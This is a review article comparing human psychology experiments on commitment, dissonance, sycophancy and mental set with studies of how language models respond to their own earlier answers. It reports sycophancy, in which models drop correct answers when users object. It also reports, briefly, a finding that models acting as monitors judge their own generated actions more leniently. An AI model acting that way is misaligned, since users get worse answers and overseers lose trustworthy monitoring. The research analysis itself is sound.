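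### Moral positions the model never took

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested whether a false claim about a model's earlier answer would change its moral judgements. Eight models rated 78 dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then presented each dilemma again with a position the model had not preferred, and described it as the previous answer of the model, the user or another AI. They counted the model as adopting that position if it now gave the position a higher probability than its original favourite. In the three models that Wang and Koch class as older (the first three rows), adoption depended heavily on whose answer the position was said to be.

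| Model | Adopted as its own previous answer | Adopted as the user's | Adopted as another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |

The effect was much smaller in most of the newer models, but every model adopted a position more often when it was attributed to the model itself than when it was attributed to another AI. Wang and Koch suggest that training against excessive agreement with users may have reduced the effect. They did not compare versions of the same model with and without such training, so other differences between the generations could also be responsible.

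On a smaller set of dilemmas, they tested which words in "Note that your previous answer was" produced the effect. Across four models, removing "your" significantly reduced adoption and removing "Note that" did not, but individual models differed. Qwen-3.7-Max adopted 36% of positions with "your" alone and 10% with neither "your" nor "Note that". GPT-4o showed the full effect only with both, adopting 81% of positions, compared with 24% with "your" alone. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini responded about equally to all versions.

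Wang and Koch also report that adopted positions lasted. After the prompt added an argument for the model's original answer, seven of the models still preferred the planted position in 26% to 47% of the cases where they had adopted it, and Qwen-2.5 did in 86%. They compare this with human commitment, in which people defend a position because they have already accepted it. But each test was a fresh call that repeated the claim about the earlier answer and added the counterargument. The model's context did not include its acceptance of the position, so that acceptance could not have caused the position to persist. The test measured how often the counterargument outweighed the planted claim.

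### Confidence over several replies

If a model gains confidence from seeing its own answer, it might grow steadily more confident as it elaborates on that answer over a long conversation. Harshavardhan (2026) tested this idea, called self-anchoring, in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 each answered 15 questions and then four follow-ups such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?"

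Confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points in Claude, mostly because of a drop of about 9 points on five open-ended questions, and did not change significantly in the other two models. One follow-up asked what the model was most and least confident about, which may have led it to mention doubts. A more serious problem appeared in a control condition, where Gemini answered the same questions five times in separate conversations and the measured error in its confidence dropped from 0.33 to almost zero after the first attempt. A model can't learn from attempts that are not in its context, so this drop probably came from the scoring. The experiment is too small and its measure too unreliable to show whether confidence builds up over a conversation.

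### Drive for consistency, response to a label or reasonable trust

Kumaran and colleagues attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency, which fits their finding that the effect disappeared when the answer came from another model. But such a drive should depend on what the model itself has done, and Wang and Koch produced a similar effect with positions that the models had not chosen. Kumaran and colleagues also didn't vary who would see the final answer or the consequences of changing it. Their results therefore don't show whether the models respond to anything like the pressure people feel to appear consistent.

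A learned response to the label explains the planted positions more directly. In the conversations used to train chat models, the assistant probably stands by its answer in the next reply more often than not. A model that has learned this pattern will tend to continue it after any text marked as its own. The pattern does not apply in the same way when the prompt attributes the answer to another model. The label would have to include more than the marker for the assistant's turn, since the word "your" was enough for some models.

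However, the label can't be the whole explanation. The content of the answer, or how closely it resembles what the model would produce, seems to matter as well. Gemma 3 12B usually rejected an obviously wrong answer even though it was presented as the model's own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten leading models as monitors of actions such as writing code, and found that their leniency was strongest towards actions they had just generated and much weaker or absent towards actions by other models or people.

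A third explanation is that models rely on their earlier answers with good reason. Someone who finds a total in their own handwriting may be right to rely on it even if the working is lost, because they probably checked it at the time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose something similar for models. A model presumably gave the answer it rated most likely, which is a reason for confidence in that answer.

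This defence works poorly for the latitude questions. The first reply contained only a letter, so no lost reasoning stood behind it, and the model could repeat the whole computation from the question. Its initial confidence already reflected that computation. If a model with confidence 0.75 treats its answer as a second, independent opinion that is right 75% of the time, its confidence rises to:

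0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.90

But the answer is not independent, so this counts the same evidence twice. Another model's answer would be better evidence, since that model might have information the first lacks. Yet the answer had no effect when it was attributed to another model, although stating that this model's accuracy was unknown may have contributed.

The defence is more plausible for a reasoning model. o1-preview reasons before it answers, but the second prompt contained only its answer. On the same kind of questions, seeing the first answer reduced the rate at which o1-preview changed its answer by 24.5 points, compared with 15.3 for GPT-4o, as one would expect if o1-preview relied on the answer partly because of the missing reasoning. This is only one pair of models, and OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to measure o1-preview's confidence. To test the idea, researchers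 could vary how much a reasoning model reasons before answering, remove the reasoning, and check whether the model relies on its answer more as the answer's accuracy rises.

The present evidence best fits the explanation that a model responds to the label on an answer, in a way that also depends on the answer's content. When the model has reasoned at length, reasonable trust in its earlier answer may add to this effect. Neither explanation requires the model to care about being consistent.

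### How stubborn models give way to users

Models also have the opposite reputation, for abandoning correct answers as soon as a user objects. Researchers call the tendency to go along with users' views sycophancy. In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) tested this by replying to models' correct answers with one of eight messages, such as "Are you sure?", a claim that most people disagree, or an insult. Since every first answer is correct, any change makes the result worse.

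The same model can be stubborn when it is only asked to reconsider and easily swayed when it is contradicted. With its first answer visible, GPT-4o changed it in 0.7% of Kumaran and colleagues' trials without advice and in 83.8% of trials with opposing advice. Showing the model its answer raised its confidence in that answer, but opposing advice lowered it by far more.

Simple sycophancy does not explain this combination. If models gave too much weight to whatever others said, supporting advice should have raised their confidence too far, and it hardly did. Sycophantic models should also be more confident in the user's answers than in their own, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that they were less confident in the user's. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential to criticism. Alternatively, people in ordinary conversation often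 mention a different answer because the first one was wrong, and models may have learned to expect a correction. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

The two errors can partly cancel each other. After opposing advice, Gemma 3 27B's confidence in its first answer was on average 0.34 too low when the answer was hidden and only 0.01 too high when it was visible. Showing the answer made less difference in GPT-4o, whose confidence was still 0.25 too low. So hiding an earlier answer removes one error but can make a model even more easily swayed by the next objection.

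The number of objections also affects a model's confidence in its answer. In another of Wang and Koch's experiments, a model gave a moral judgement and then read arguments from three copies of itself, which the researchers had assigned to support or oppose it. Five of the seven models, all except Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, became more confident in their first judgement even when two of the three copies opposed it. When all three opposed it, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max lost confidence. Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5 lost confidence more gradually as the number of opponents grew.

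Wang and Koch compare this with classic studies of conformity, in which people resist a majority much more easily if they have one ally. But in their own experiment, the ally also gave an argument for the model's first answer. Finding out whether the ally's presence or its argument made the difference would require an ally that agreed without giving a reason.

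## Cognitive dissonance: attitudes after writing an essay

Research on cognitive dissonance often starts with people arguing for something they do not believe, whereas commitment research starts with an answer they have already given or accepted. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do dull tasks for an hour, then paid them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. The students who were paid $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who were paid $20 did.

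In Festinger's theory, as *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* summarises it, people feel discomfort when related cognitions conflict, which motivates them to remove the conflict. Cognitions include attitudes, beliefs and knowledge of one's own actions. Being paid $20 gave a student a good reason to lie, but a student paid $1 had no such reason and could reduce the conflict by deciding that the tasks had been fairly interesting after all.

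Later researchers varied choice instead of payment. In the usual version of this experiment, which psychologists call induced compliance, students write arguments for a policy they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and tells the others to write. According to dissonance theory, students who wrote under orders can blame the experimenter, so their attitudes should change less. Both groups write the same kind of arguments, so the arguments alone should not make their attitudes differ. Researchers therefore came to treat free choice as the decisive condition.

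Daryl Bem's self-perception theory predicts the same difference without assuming any discomfort. Bem proposed that people work out their own attitudes partly from their behaviour, much as an observer would. A voluntary essay is better evidence of its writer's views than one written under orders. A choice effect therefore cannot show which theory is right, but evidence of discomfort can help. In a 1974 experiment by Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper, people who could blame a pill for feeling tense changed their attitudes less, which self-perception theory does not predict. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* describes a later compromise, in which self-perception theory applies when attitudes are vague and dissonance theory applies when an action clearly contradicts an attitude.

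### The replication in 39 laboratories

The largest test of the choice effect did not find it. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 students in 19 countries. They adapted a 1983 experiment that had found a very large effect (d = 2.40) with ten people in each condition. Nearly all the laboratories used a rise in tuition fees as the unpopular policy. Two groups wrote arguments for the policy, one after being reminded that they could refuse and the other after simply being told to write. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the university to look into.

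| | Policy essay, free choice | Policy essay, no choice | Neutral essay, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since an earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Discomfort while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |

The reminder made students feel freer but did not change their attitudes. The difference in support between the two groups that wrote for the policy was d = −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). Earlier meta-analyses of induced compliance had found average effects of 0.51 and 0.81. Students who wrote for the policy did support it slightly more than students who wrote about something else (d = 0.26).

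Dissonance could explain that small effect, but the students may also have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. Vaidis and colleagues point out that students who wrote for the policy felt more discomfort and conflict, and self-perception theory does not involve such feelings. However, the students who felt most uncomfortable supported the policy least. This does not refute dissonance theory, because strong opponents may have felt worse and changed their minds less. But it provides no evidence that discomfort caused the change.

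Critics replied that the students without a choice still felt moderately free, since their average rating was near the middle of the scale. In *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), members of the replication team answer that ratings in that condition were even higher in nine earlier experiments that researchers had interpreted as support for the theory. Another group of critics reanalysed the data and found that students who felt freer changed their attitudes more after writing for the policy. But the experimenters had not assigned those feelings at random, and someone who strongly opposed the policy might both feel less free and change less.

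Sleegers and colleagues also list about 100 earlier induced-compliance experiments. Most had fewer than 25 people per condition, and none was preregistered. The choice effect may still exist in circumstances the replication did not test, but it is much less certain than textbooks suggest.

### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o through the ChatGPT website in October 2024. Their first study had 150 conversations. In 50 of them, the researchers told the model that it could freely choose whether to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, but that they already had some essays against him and needed more in favour. In another 50, they offered the same choice but said they already had some essays in favour and needed more against. In the last 50, they asked for an essay about the normal distribution.

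After GPT-4o wrote an essay of about 600 words, the researchers sent a second message that introduced an "unrelated task", and they told the model not to base its answers on the previous task. GPT-4o then rated Putin from 1 to 7 on his leadership, his impact on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that no answer could affect another, then combined the four ratings into one score.

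The ratings followed the essays despite the instruction. Compared with the essay on statistics, an essay for Putin raised the score by d = 2.16 and an essay against him lowered it by d = 1.80. The two kinds of essay differed by d = 3.78. These values are not comparable with those from human experiments, which Lehr and colleagues note are far smaller, because d here depends on how much one model's repeated answers vary. The raw shifts are more informative. GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing to write a positive essay than after choosing to write a negative one, and his impact on Russia 2 points higher, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025). The researchers got the same result with essays on Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

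The second study added conversations in which the prompt told GPT-4o that it "must" write a particular kind of essay, without offering a choice, and ended with a sentence beginning "I insist". There were 900 conversations, 150 for each combination of essay and instruction. The scores below are in standard deviations, with the average rating at zero.

| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
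| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between for and against | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| The same gap as d | 3.23 | 4.18 |

Offering a choice made the gap about a third larger, so about three quarters of the gap was there without it. If the separate questions followed the same proportions, choice accounted for roughly 0.4 to 0.5 points of the gaps of 1.5 to 2 points. The direct effect of choice looks weaker for essays against Putin, partly because offering a choice slightly raised all the ratings. That effect was not quite significant in the analysis that used only GPT-4o's numerical ratings and ignored its verbal ones. Measured against the essays on statistics, choice increased the effects of writing for and against Putin by similar amounts.

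Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin for quality and for how positive they were. Controlling for these ratings hardly reduced the effect of choice. This makes it less likely that the effect arose because GPT-4o wrote more persuasive essays when it had a choice, although four ratings by another model could miss differences that affected GPT-4o.

### The argument from choice to a self

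Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human self, meaning something that plays a similar role in producing its behaviour. They do not claim that it is conscious or feels discomfort, and they describe the effect as a kind of mimicry. Their argument has five steps:

1. A positive essay in the context may make later text more positive, but this effect should be the same whether the model chose the essay or wrote it under orders.
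2. GPT-4o's ratings moved further when the prompt offered a choice, and the quality of the essays does not explain the difference.
3. Something besides the essay's tone must therefore have contributed, and it resembles the human drive for consistency.
4. In people, choice matters because they relate the act to themselves. The main theories of attitude change all assume a self of some kind.
5. GPT-4o therefore has something that works like a self, at least as a point of reference.

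In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) object to the first step. Everything a model produces depends on its context, including the sentence that offers a choice. Small changes in wording or format can greatly change a model's answers, and people don't generally take those effects as evidence of a self.

The two choice prompts differ from the orders in more than the choice. They explain which essays the researchers already have, leave the side open in the final request, and lack the words "must" and "I insist". Vaidis and colleagues controlled this better in people, because both of their groups read that the university had already collected arguments against the policy. Any of these differences may therefore have caused the gap between GPT-4o's ratings with and without a choice.

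Cummins and colleagues also repeated the first study three times, with GPT-4o writing the essay in some conversations and the user supplying it in others. The ratings moved in the direction of the essay in both cases, whether the exchange took place on the chat website, as separate messages through the API, or in a single message with labels for the two speakers. GPT-4o therefore does not need to have written the essay for its ratings to shift.

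Authorship may still make a difference. People can also change their minds after reading someone else's essay, and writing one could have a further effect. Cummins and colleagues go too far in arguing that a model does not meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's, since in the experiments on commitment the label on an answer strongly affected confidence. Their results weaken the case for dissonance as the cause of the basic shift, but leave the choice effect unexplained, because the researchers repeated only the study in which every prompt about Putin offered a choice.

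In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues deny that they treated GPT-4o as a person and repeat that they described mimicry, not sentience. They also present new data that they say invalidate their critics' evidence. To support their original conclusion, the data would have to show that choice matters because of the model's own role rather than the wording of the request, which a larger shift after the model's own essays would not establish by itself.

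### What GPT-4o could be reproducing

If free choice has little effect on people's attitudes, GPT-4o's sensitivity to it can't simply be a copy of how people behave in the laboratory. The model may have learned the effect from psychology books. Its training text probably contains many accounts of induced-compliance experiments in which free choice affected people's attitudes, and Lehr and colleagues used a standard request from these experiments.

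The model could also have learned how people interpret what others write. Suppose a reader thinks a writer is equally likely to be an admirer or a critic of Putin. Suppose also that 90% of admirers and 60% of critics would write a positive essay if asked for one but left free to choose. By Bayes' rule, a positive essay raises the probability that the writer is an admirer to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If everyone has to write a positive essay, the probability stays at 50%.

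Real readers do not discount essays written under orders this completely. In 1967, Edward Jones and Victor Harris had people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimate the writers' true attitudes. Readers assumed the writers believed what they had written, even when they knew the writers had been assigned a side, but they assumed it more strongly when the writers had chosen their side. GPT-4o's ratings show the same pattern, shifting a lot when the model was ordered to write the essay and more when it was given a choice.

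This explanation suits a language model well. When GPT-4o rates Putin, it continues a text in which the assistant has just written an essay about him, and an author who freely praised Putin is more likely to go on to rate him highly. This is close to the process Bem described in people, except that the model may treat the assistant like any other writer. Lehr told the Harvard Gazette that dissonance is not known to be embedded in language as biases about groups are. But the habit of inferring writers' views from what they freely choose to say could easily be embedded in language, whether or not writing an essay changes anyone's mind.

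One might still call this an analogue of a self, since the model has to keep track of what the assistant wrote and why. Lehr and colleagues' claim is modest enough to allow that reading. But this kind of self would not involve a drive for consistency, and a character in a story could have the same kind.

### Experiments that could separate the accounts

More experiments in which a model writes an essay and then rates the essay's topic would not show which process is responsible. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) turned each psychological theory into a program that controls a character played by Gemma 2, an open model from 2024. A character based on dissonance theory lists its attitudes, beliefs and actions, looks for conflicts, notes any discomfort and picks a way to resolve it. A character based on Bem's theory answers three questions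 about itself. A third is based on Elliot Aronson's theory, in which the only conflicts that matter are those with one's view of oneself as moral or competent.

All three kinds of character changed their attitudes as people had in three classic experiments, including a version of the dull-task study. The researchers had to adjust the simulations repeatedly to get stable results. In early versions, for example, starting every character in the same café unintentionally created dissonance in some. Characters played by Gemma 2 without any of these programs showed no attitude change in any condition. So earlier text does not always change a model's stated attitudes, and when it does, very different processes can produce the same change.

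A better test would present the same essay either in the assistant's message or as another model's work, and describe its author as acting either freely or under orders. If the effect depends on something like a self, choice should matter much more when the essay is labelled as the model's own. If the model treats a free choice as evidence about Putin, or the wording changes how much the essay influences later text, choice should matter for both authors. The researchers could also ask the model what the other author thinks of Putin. If choice affects that answer but not the model's own rating, that would show that the model infers writers' attitudes from their choices, and that its own ratings depend on those inferences only when it is the writer.

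Researchers could test whether choice itself causes the effect by rewording the request. They could remove "I insist", explain in both conditions which essays they already have, or offer the choice in wording very different from that of the classic experiments. If the effect remained after all these changes, it would be less likely to come from one phrase or from a study the model had memorised. Using the same essay in both conditions would also remove the need for another model to judge essay quality.

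One result is predictable from how these models work. Suppose GPT-4o is ordered to write an essay, and an experimenter then edits the conversation history so that the request offers a choice. The model's probabilities for its next answer will be the same as if the request had offered the choice from the start. The choice effect can therefore depend only on the record of a choice, not on the act of choosing, whereas in people the two normally occur together.

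Newer models also need testing. GPT-4o was far more likely than GPT-5.4 to adopt a moral position falsely described as its own earlier answer. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* reports that the order of evidence in a criminal case affected GPT-5.2's judgements of guilt, but much less than GPT-4o's. Neither result concerns dissonance, but both are reasons not to assume that current models would respond to the Putin essays as GPT-4o did in 2024.

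### Dissonance as a name for conflicting evidence

Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, use the term cognitive dissonance for a different situation. They asked GPT-4o, Grok-3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5-9B to rate their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Each model then wrote a statement contradicting its own position. They presented that statement as coming from one of four sources, ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and as backed by one of four levels of evidence, ranging from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. Then they asked for the rating again.

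They call their measure trust elasticity:

trust elasticity = shift towards the opposing statement / (source level × evidence level)

The source and evidence levels both run from 1 to 4. A shift of two points scores 2 with the weakest source and evidence but only 0.125 with the strongest, because a model that shifts its position on weak grounds is easier to persuade. On clearly false claims, averages ranged from 0.02 for Qwen to 0.26 for Llama, which Qi and Lerman describe as close to zero. But a model that moved one point in all 16 combinations of source and evidence would average only 0.27, so Llama's score does not show that it was immune to persuasion. All four models moved further on claims that exaggerated a real effect or stated a reasonable view in absolute terms than on the clearly false ones. Llama averaged 0.73 on the absolute claims.

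Qi and Lerman also compared these shifts with two measures of uncertainty in Llama and Qwen. In Qwen, larger shifts correlated with a bigger gap between its stated confidence and the certainty in its answer probabilities. In Llama, larger shifts correlated with larger changes in how spread out the answer probabilities were. Both correlations were weak (0.18 and 0.19).

Festinger's definition covers a belief that conflicts with new evidence, as in his example of a smoker who learns that smoking is harmful and finds reasons to doubt it. But Qi and Lerman did not have their models argue for a view as their own and then rate it. They also did not vary the models' freedom to do so or look for signs of discomfort. Their experiment is closer to those in which a model received advice against its first answer, and a shift towards the findings of a large trial backed by the World Health Organization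 may simply be good reasoning.

The two uses of the term also lead to different predictions. In the essay experiments, dissonance theory predicts that ratings will move towards the essay, and move further when the model is given a choice, so the results could have counted against a humanlike effect. Lehr and colleagues had predicted that a choice would make no difference to GPT-4o. Qi and Lerman count persuasion, resistance and a shift in the opposite direction as three ways to resolve dissonance. A model has to do one of these, so none of its ratings could show that dissonance was absent.

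## Mental set: repeating a method that used to work

Earlier experience can shape how people solve a problem as well as what they believe about it. In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out an amount of water using three jars. In one problem, jar A holds 21 units, jar B holds 127 and jar C holds 3, and the goal is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour out enough water to fill A once and C twice:

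B − A − 2C = 127 − 21 − 6 = 100

A mental set, also known as the Einstellung effect, is the tendency to repeat a method that used to work even when a simpler one is available. In one experiment, people had to measure out a goal amount using three jars, A, B and C. One group practised on several problems that could all be solved with the formula B − A − 2C. In a later problem, the jars held 23, 49 and 3, and the goal was 20. The formula still worked (49 − 23 − 6 = 20), but so did A − C (23 − 3 = 20). Most people who had practised the long formula used it again, while almost everyone who had not practised it used the short one.

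Luchins also gave people problems that the formula cannot solve. *Mind the Trap*, a later experiment, adapted the task and included a problem of this kind, with jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a goal of 6. The formula gives 9, but A − C gives 6. In one of Luchins's tests with schoolchildren, 58% failed such a problem. When the experimenters told the children that the test was timed and would affect their grades, 97% failed.

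Reusing a formula that has worked ten times is often sensible, because looking for a better one takes effort. It is a mistake in the 20-unit problem only if the person is supposed to find the shortest solution, as the instructions in *Mind the Trap* required.

Functional fixedness and perseveration are related to mental set but describe different mistakes. Functional fixedness is failing to see that an object can be used in a new way. In Karl Duncker's candle problem, people have to attach a candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks. They can tack the empty box to the wall as a shelf, but many miss this because they see the box only as a container. Perseveration is continuing with a response after feedback has shown that it is wrong. Someone who uses the long formula on the 20-unit problem gets the right amount of water, so they get no such feedback.

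To look for a mental set in a language model, an experimenter would put practice problems in the context, follow them with a problem that has both a long and a short solution, and compare the result with a run without practice. Both solutions are correct, so the experimenter has to check which method the model used as well as whether its answer is right.

### Sums with a shortcut

Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, used a similar design with school arithmetic. Solving 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ? requires adding the numbers on the left and subtracting 3. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, there is a shortcut: the sevens cancel, leaving only 5 and 9 to add. They gave Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion weights) and GPT-4o six problems of each kind, with and without the other kind first. If the models formed a mental set as people do, working through the problems without a shortcut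 first should have made them use more steps on the problems with one.

Earlier problems did not change the number of steps a model took. It took one step when it answered directly and got the right answer, and three when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Earlier problems raised accuracy in eight of the 12 comparisons, left it unchanged in three and lowered it in one, where the smaller Llama went from one correct answer to none.

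Haq and colleagues still conclude that the models show mental sets, because the models needed several steps to reach their best accuracy. But the models took the extra steps because they were asked to reason, whereas a mental set comes from working on earlier problems.

The accuracy figures are also doubtful. Three of the 12 solutions printed in the paper are wrong. For example, it gives 15 as the missing number in 14 + 5 + 3 = ? + 3, but the correct answer is 19. If the researchers scored the models against these solutions, a model that made no mistakes would have got four out of six on the shortcut problems and five out of six on the long ones. Those are the highest scores any model reached. Some models may therefore have solved every problem, and the shortcut problems may have looked harder only because more of their printed solutions were wrong.

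### Sets that come from training

In people, a mental set can form within minutes or over a career. *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* distinguishes a short-term set, which comes from repeating one solution, from a long-term set, which comes from existing knowledge, especially expertise. Water-jar problems produce a short-term set, while a doctor who mistakes an unusual case for a common illness shows a long-term one.

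For a language model, a short-term set would depend on text in the context and a long-term set on the weights. Two well-known studies that use the term "Einstellung effect" for models test only long-term sets.

The older study, *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023), used puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*. Contestants sort 16 words into four groups of four, and the puzzle writers deliberately include words that seem to belong together but don't. In one puzzle, "Churchill", "Marx" and "Castro" suggest historical figures, but "Castro" belongs with "Canal Street" and "Darlinghurst" in a group of gay villages. GPT-4 did much worse than the show's contestants. Including as many as ten solved puzzles in the prompt did not help.

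Psychologists often create this kind of fixation by showing people wrong answers before they see the puzzle. In the quiz show, the misleading words are part of the puzzle, and they mislead a model because of associations it learned in training, not because of an earlier turn in the conversation.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, tested newer models on medical diagnosis. They built 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. One description in each pair is a typical case. The other, the trap, is almost identical, but a few decisive details now point to a different disease. The main measure is the bias trap rate:

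bias trap rate = trap cases given the original diagnosis / pairs whose typical case the model diagnosed correctly

The rate was 52% for GPT-5, 61% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that chose between the two diseases by coin toss would have a rate of 50% without any mental set. It would get about half of the typical cases right, then give the original diagnosis in half of the corresponding trap cases. But it would get the other half of those trap cases right, while GPT-5 got only 29% of them right, so GPT-5 did lean towards the original diagnosis.

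GPT-5 was also one of three models that checked the trap cases, and a pair entered the test only if at least two of the three marked the new diagnosis correct. GPT-5 had therefore probably marked correct many diagnoses that it later failed to reach by itself. Checking a named diagnosis against the evidence may be easier for a model than coming up with it.

Chen and colleagues built an agent that uses such checks. It lists candidate diseases, searches the medical literature for evidence that distinguishes them, and penalises a candidate when an expected finding is missing. With Qwen3-32B as the underlying model, these checks lowered the bias trap rate from 43% to 38%. Adding worked cases from a separate training set lowered it to 34%.

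Starting a new conversation would not have helped, because each case was already in a separate conversation. Relevant evidence or further training can weaken a mental set that comes from training. If the set comes from the context, deleting the earlier problems should be enough to remove it.

### Opposite verdicts from card sorting

The Wisconsin card sorting test measures perseveration. A participant matches each new card to one of four reference cards by the colour, shape or number of its symbols. Only one of these features determines the correct match, and the participant has to work out which one from being told whether each match is right or wrong. Later the experimenter changes the rule without saying so. Answers that still follow the old rule are perseverative errors. A few are unavoidable, because the participant discovers the change only by getting a match wrong.

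Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, gave this test to three models from 2024 and to 30 people. The rule changed after ten correct matches in a row, so the practical maximum with 64 cards was five completed rules. People completed 4.7 on average, and the table shows the models' averages.

| Model | Text, direct answer | Text, step-by-step reasoning | Images, step-by-step reasoning |
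|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.4 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their six open models, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, sorted only 27% to 44% of cards correctly, compared with 70% to 80% in earlier studies of people. Accuracy did not improve as a model saw more cards under the same rule, and it fell as the conversation went on.

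The main difference is that de Langis and colleagues did not let the models reason. They argued that the human versions of their tests prevent slow, deliberate thinking, so the models should answer directly too. When Hao and colleagues required direct answers, their models usually failed to complete even one rule. The two studies agree about direct answers, and only one tested reasoning. Other differences may have widened the gap between their results. The open models were mostly weaker, and their rule changed every 10 to 15 cards whether or not they had found it. But these differences can't explain the gap between the first two columns of the table, because the models and cards are the same in both.

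Reasoning may help partly because it leaves a record. If a model writes that the rule is probably colour, that guess can stay in the context for the next card. When the model answers directly, the context contains only choices and feedback, so it has to work out the rule from them again for each card.

Most of the time, the models without reasoning had no old rule to get stuck on. In Hao and colleagues' text condition, they averaged between 10 and 16 perseverative errors and between 23 and 30 errors of other kinds. De Langis and colleagues report perseveration rates between 31% and 50% of all answers, but someone who picked one of the three rules at random for each card would follow the previous rule a third of the time. The two Gemma models, at 31% and 36%, were close to that baseline. Qwen2-7B, at 50%, was well above it and may really have perseverated.

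Memorisation is unlikely to explain the good results, because the pattern was the same when Hao and colleagues disguised the test as a survey of alien planets, with orbits, atmospheres and moons in place of shapes, colours and numbers. The models did worse, however, without the sentence telling them that the rule would never combine features. Gemini's average fell from 4.8 completed rules to 2.6 and GPT-4o's from 4.6 to 3.5, though Claude's fell only from 5.0 to 4.7.

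Newer reasoning models do well on the text version. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each rule was complete after five correct matches in a row, and the score was five divided by the number of cards used, so finishing in eight cards scored 0.63. The best models matched or exceeded the human range on text. The human comparison group had only 11 people, whose average score rose from 0.78 to 0.84 when they could see their earlier moves, as the models always could.

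With images, the weaker models made most of their errors after finding the right rule, either drifting away from it or going back to a rule that feedback had already excluded. Automatic notes restating the current guess and the latest feedback seemed to help on the harder image version, though the improvement narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). A model can also seem inflexible because it sees poorly. If it misreads a card, the feedback can mislead it into rejecting the right rule. GPT-4o almost always counted six cards in Hao and colleagues' pictures when there were five.

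### Task switches in a conversation

In card sorting only the rule changes, but in an ordinary conversation the task itself can change, as when a user asks for a summary and then for help with algebra. Gupta and colleagues found that such a switch can lower or raise the accuracy of GPT-4 and Mistral-7B. They filled the earlier turns with correct answers, so the models' own mistakes could not have caused the drops. How much a switch hurt accuracy correlated only weakly with how different the tasks were. When the final task was judging film reviews, no earlier task changed any model's accuracy by more than about 5%.

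Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, extended the tests to images. They gave four models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-VL, up to five solved examples of one task and then a question from another. After five text examples, performance on image tasks was 19% to 43% lower than after five examples of the same image task. The loss from switching from images to text was 1% to 8%.

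Carryover is usually defined by comparison with an empty history, but these percentages come from a comparison with helpful examples. Suppose a model gets 60% of image questions right with no history, 80% after similar questions and 60% after algebra. The algebra has done no harm, but Kawarada and colleagues' measure would show a loss of 25%. Some of the image tasks require very short answers or captions in a particular style, which a model can pick up from examples, so much of the loss may come from the missing examples. Their method has the advantage of keeping the number of earlier examples the same, which a comparison with an empty history cannot do.

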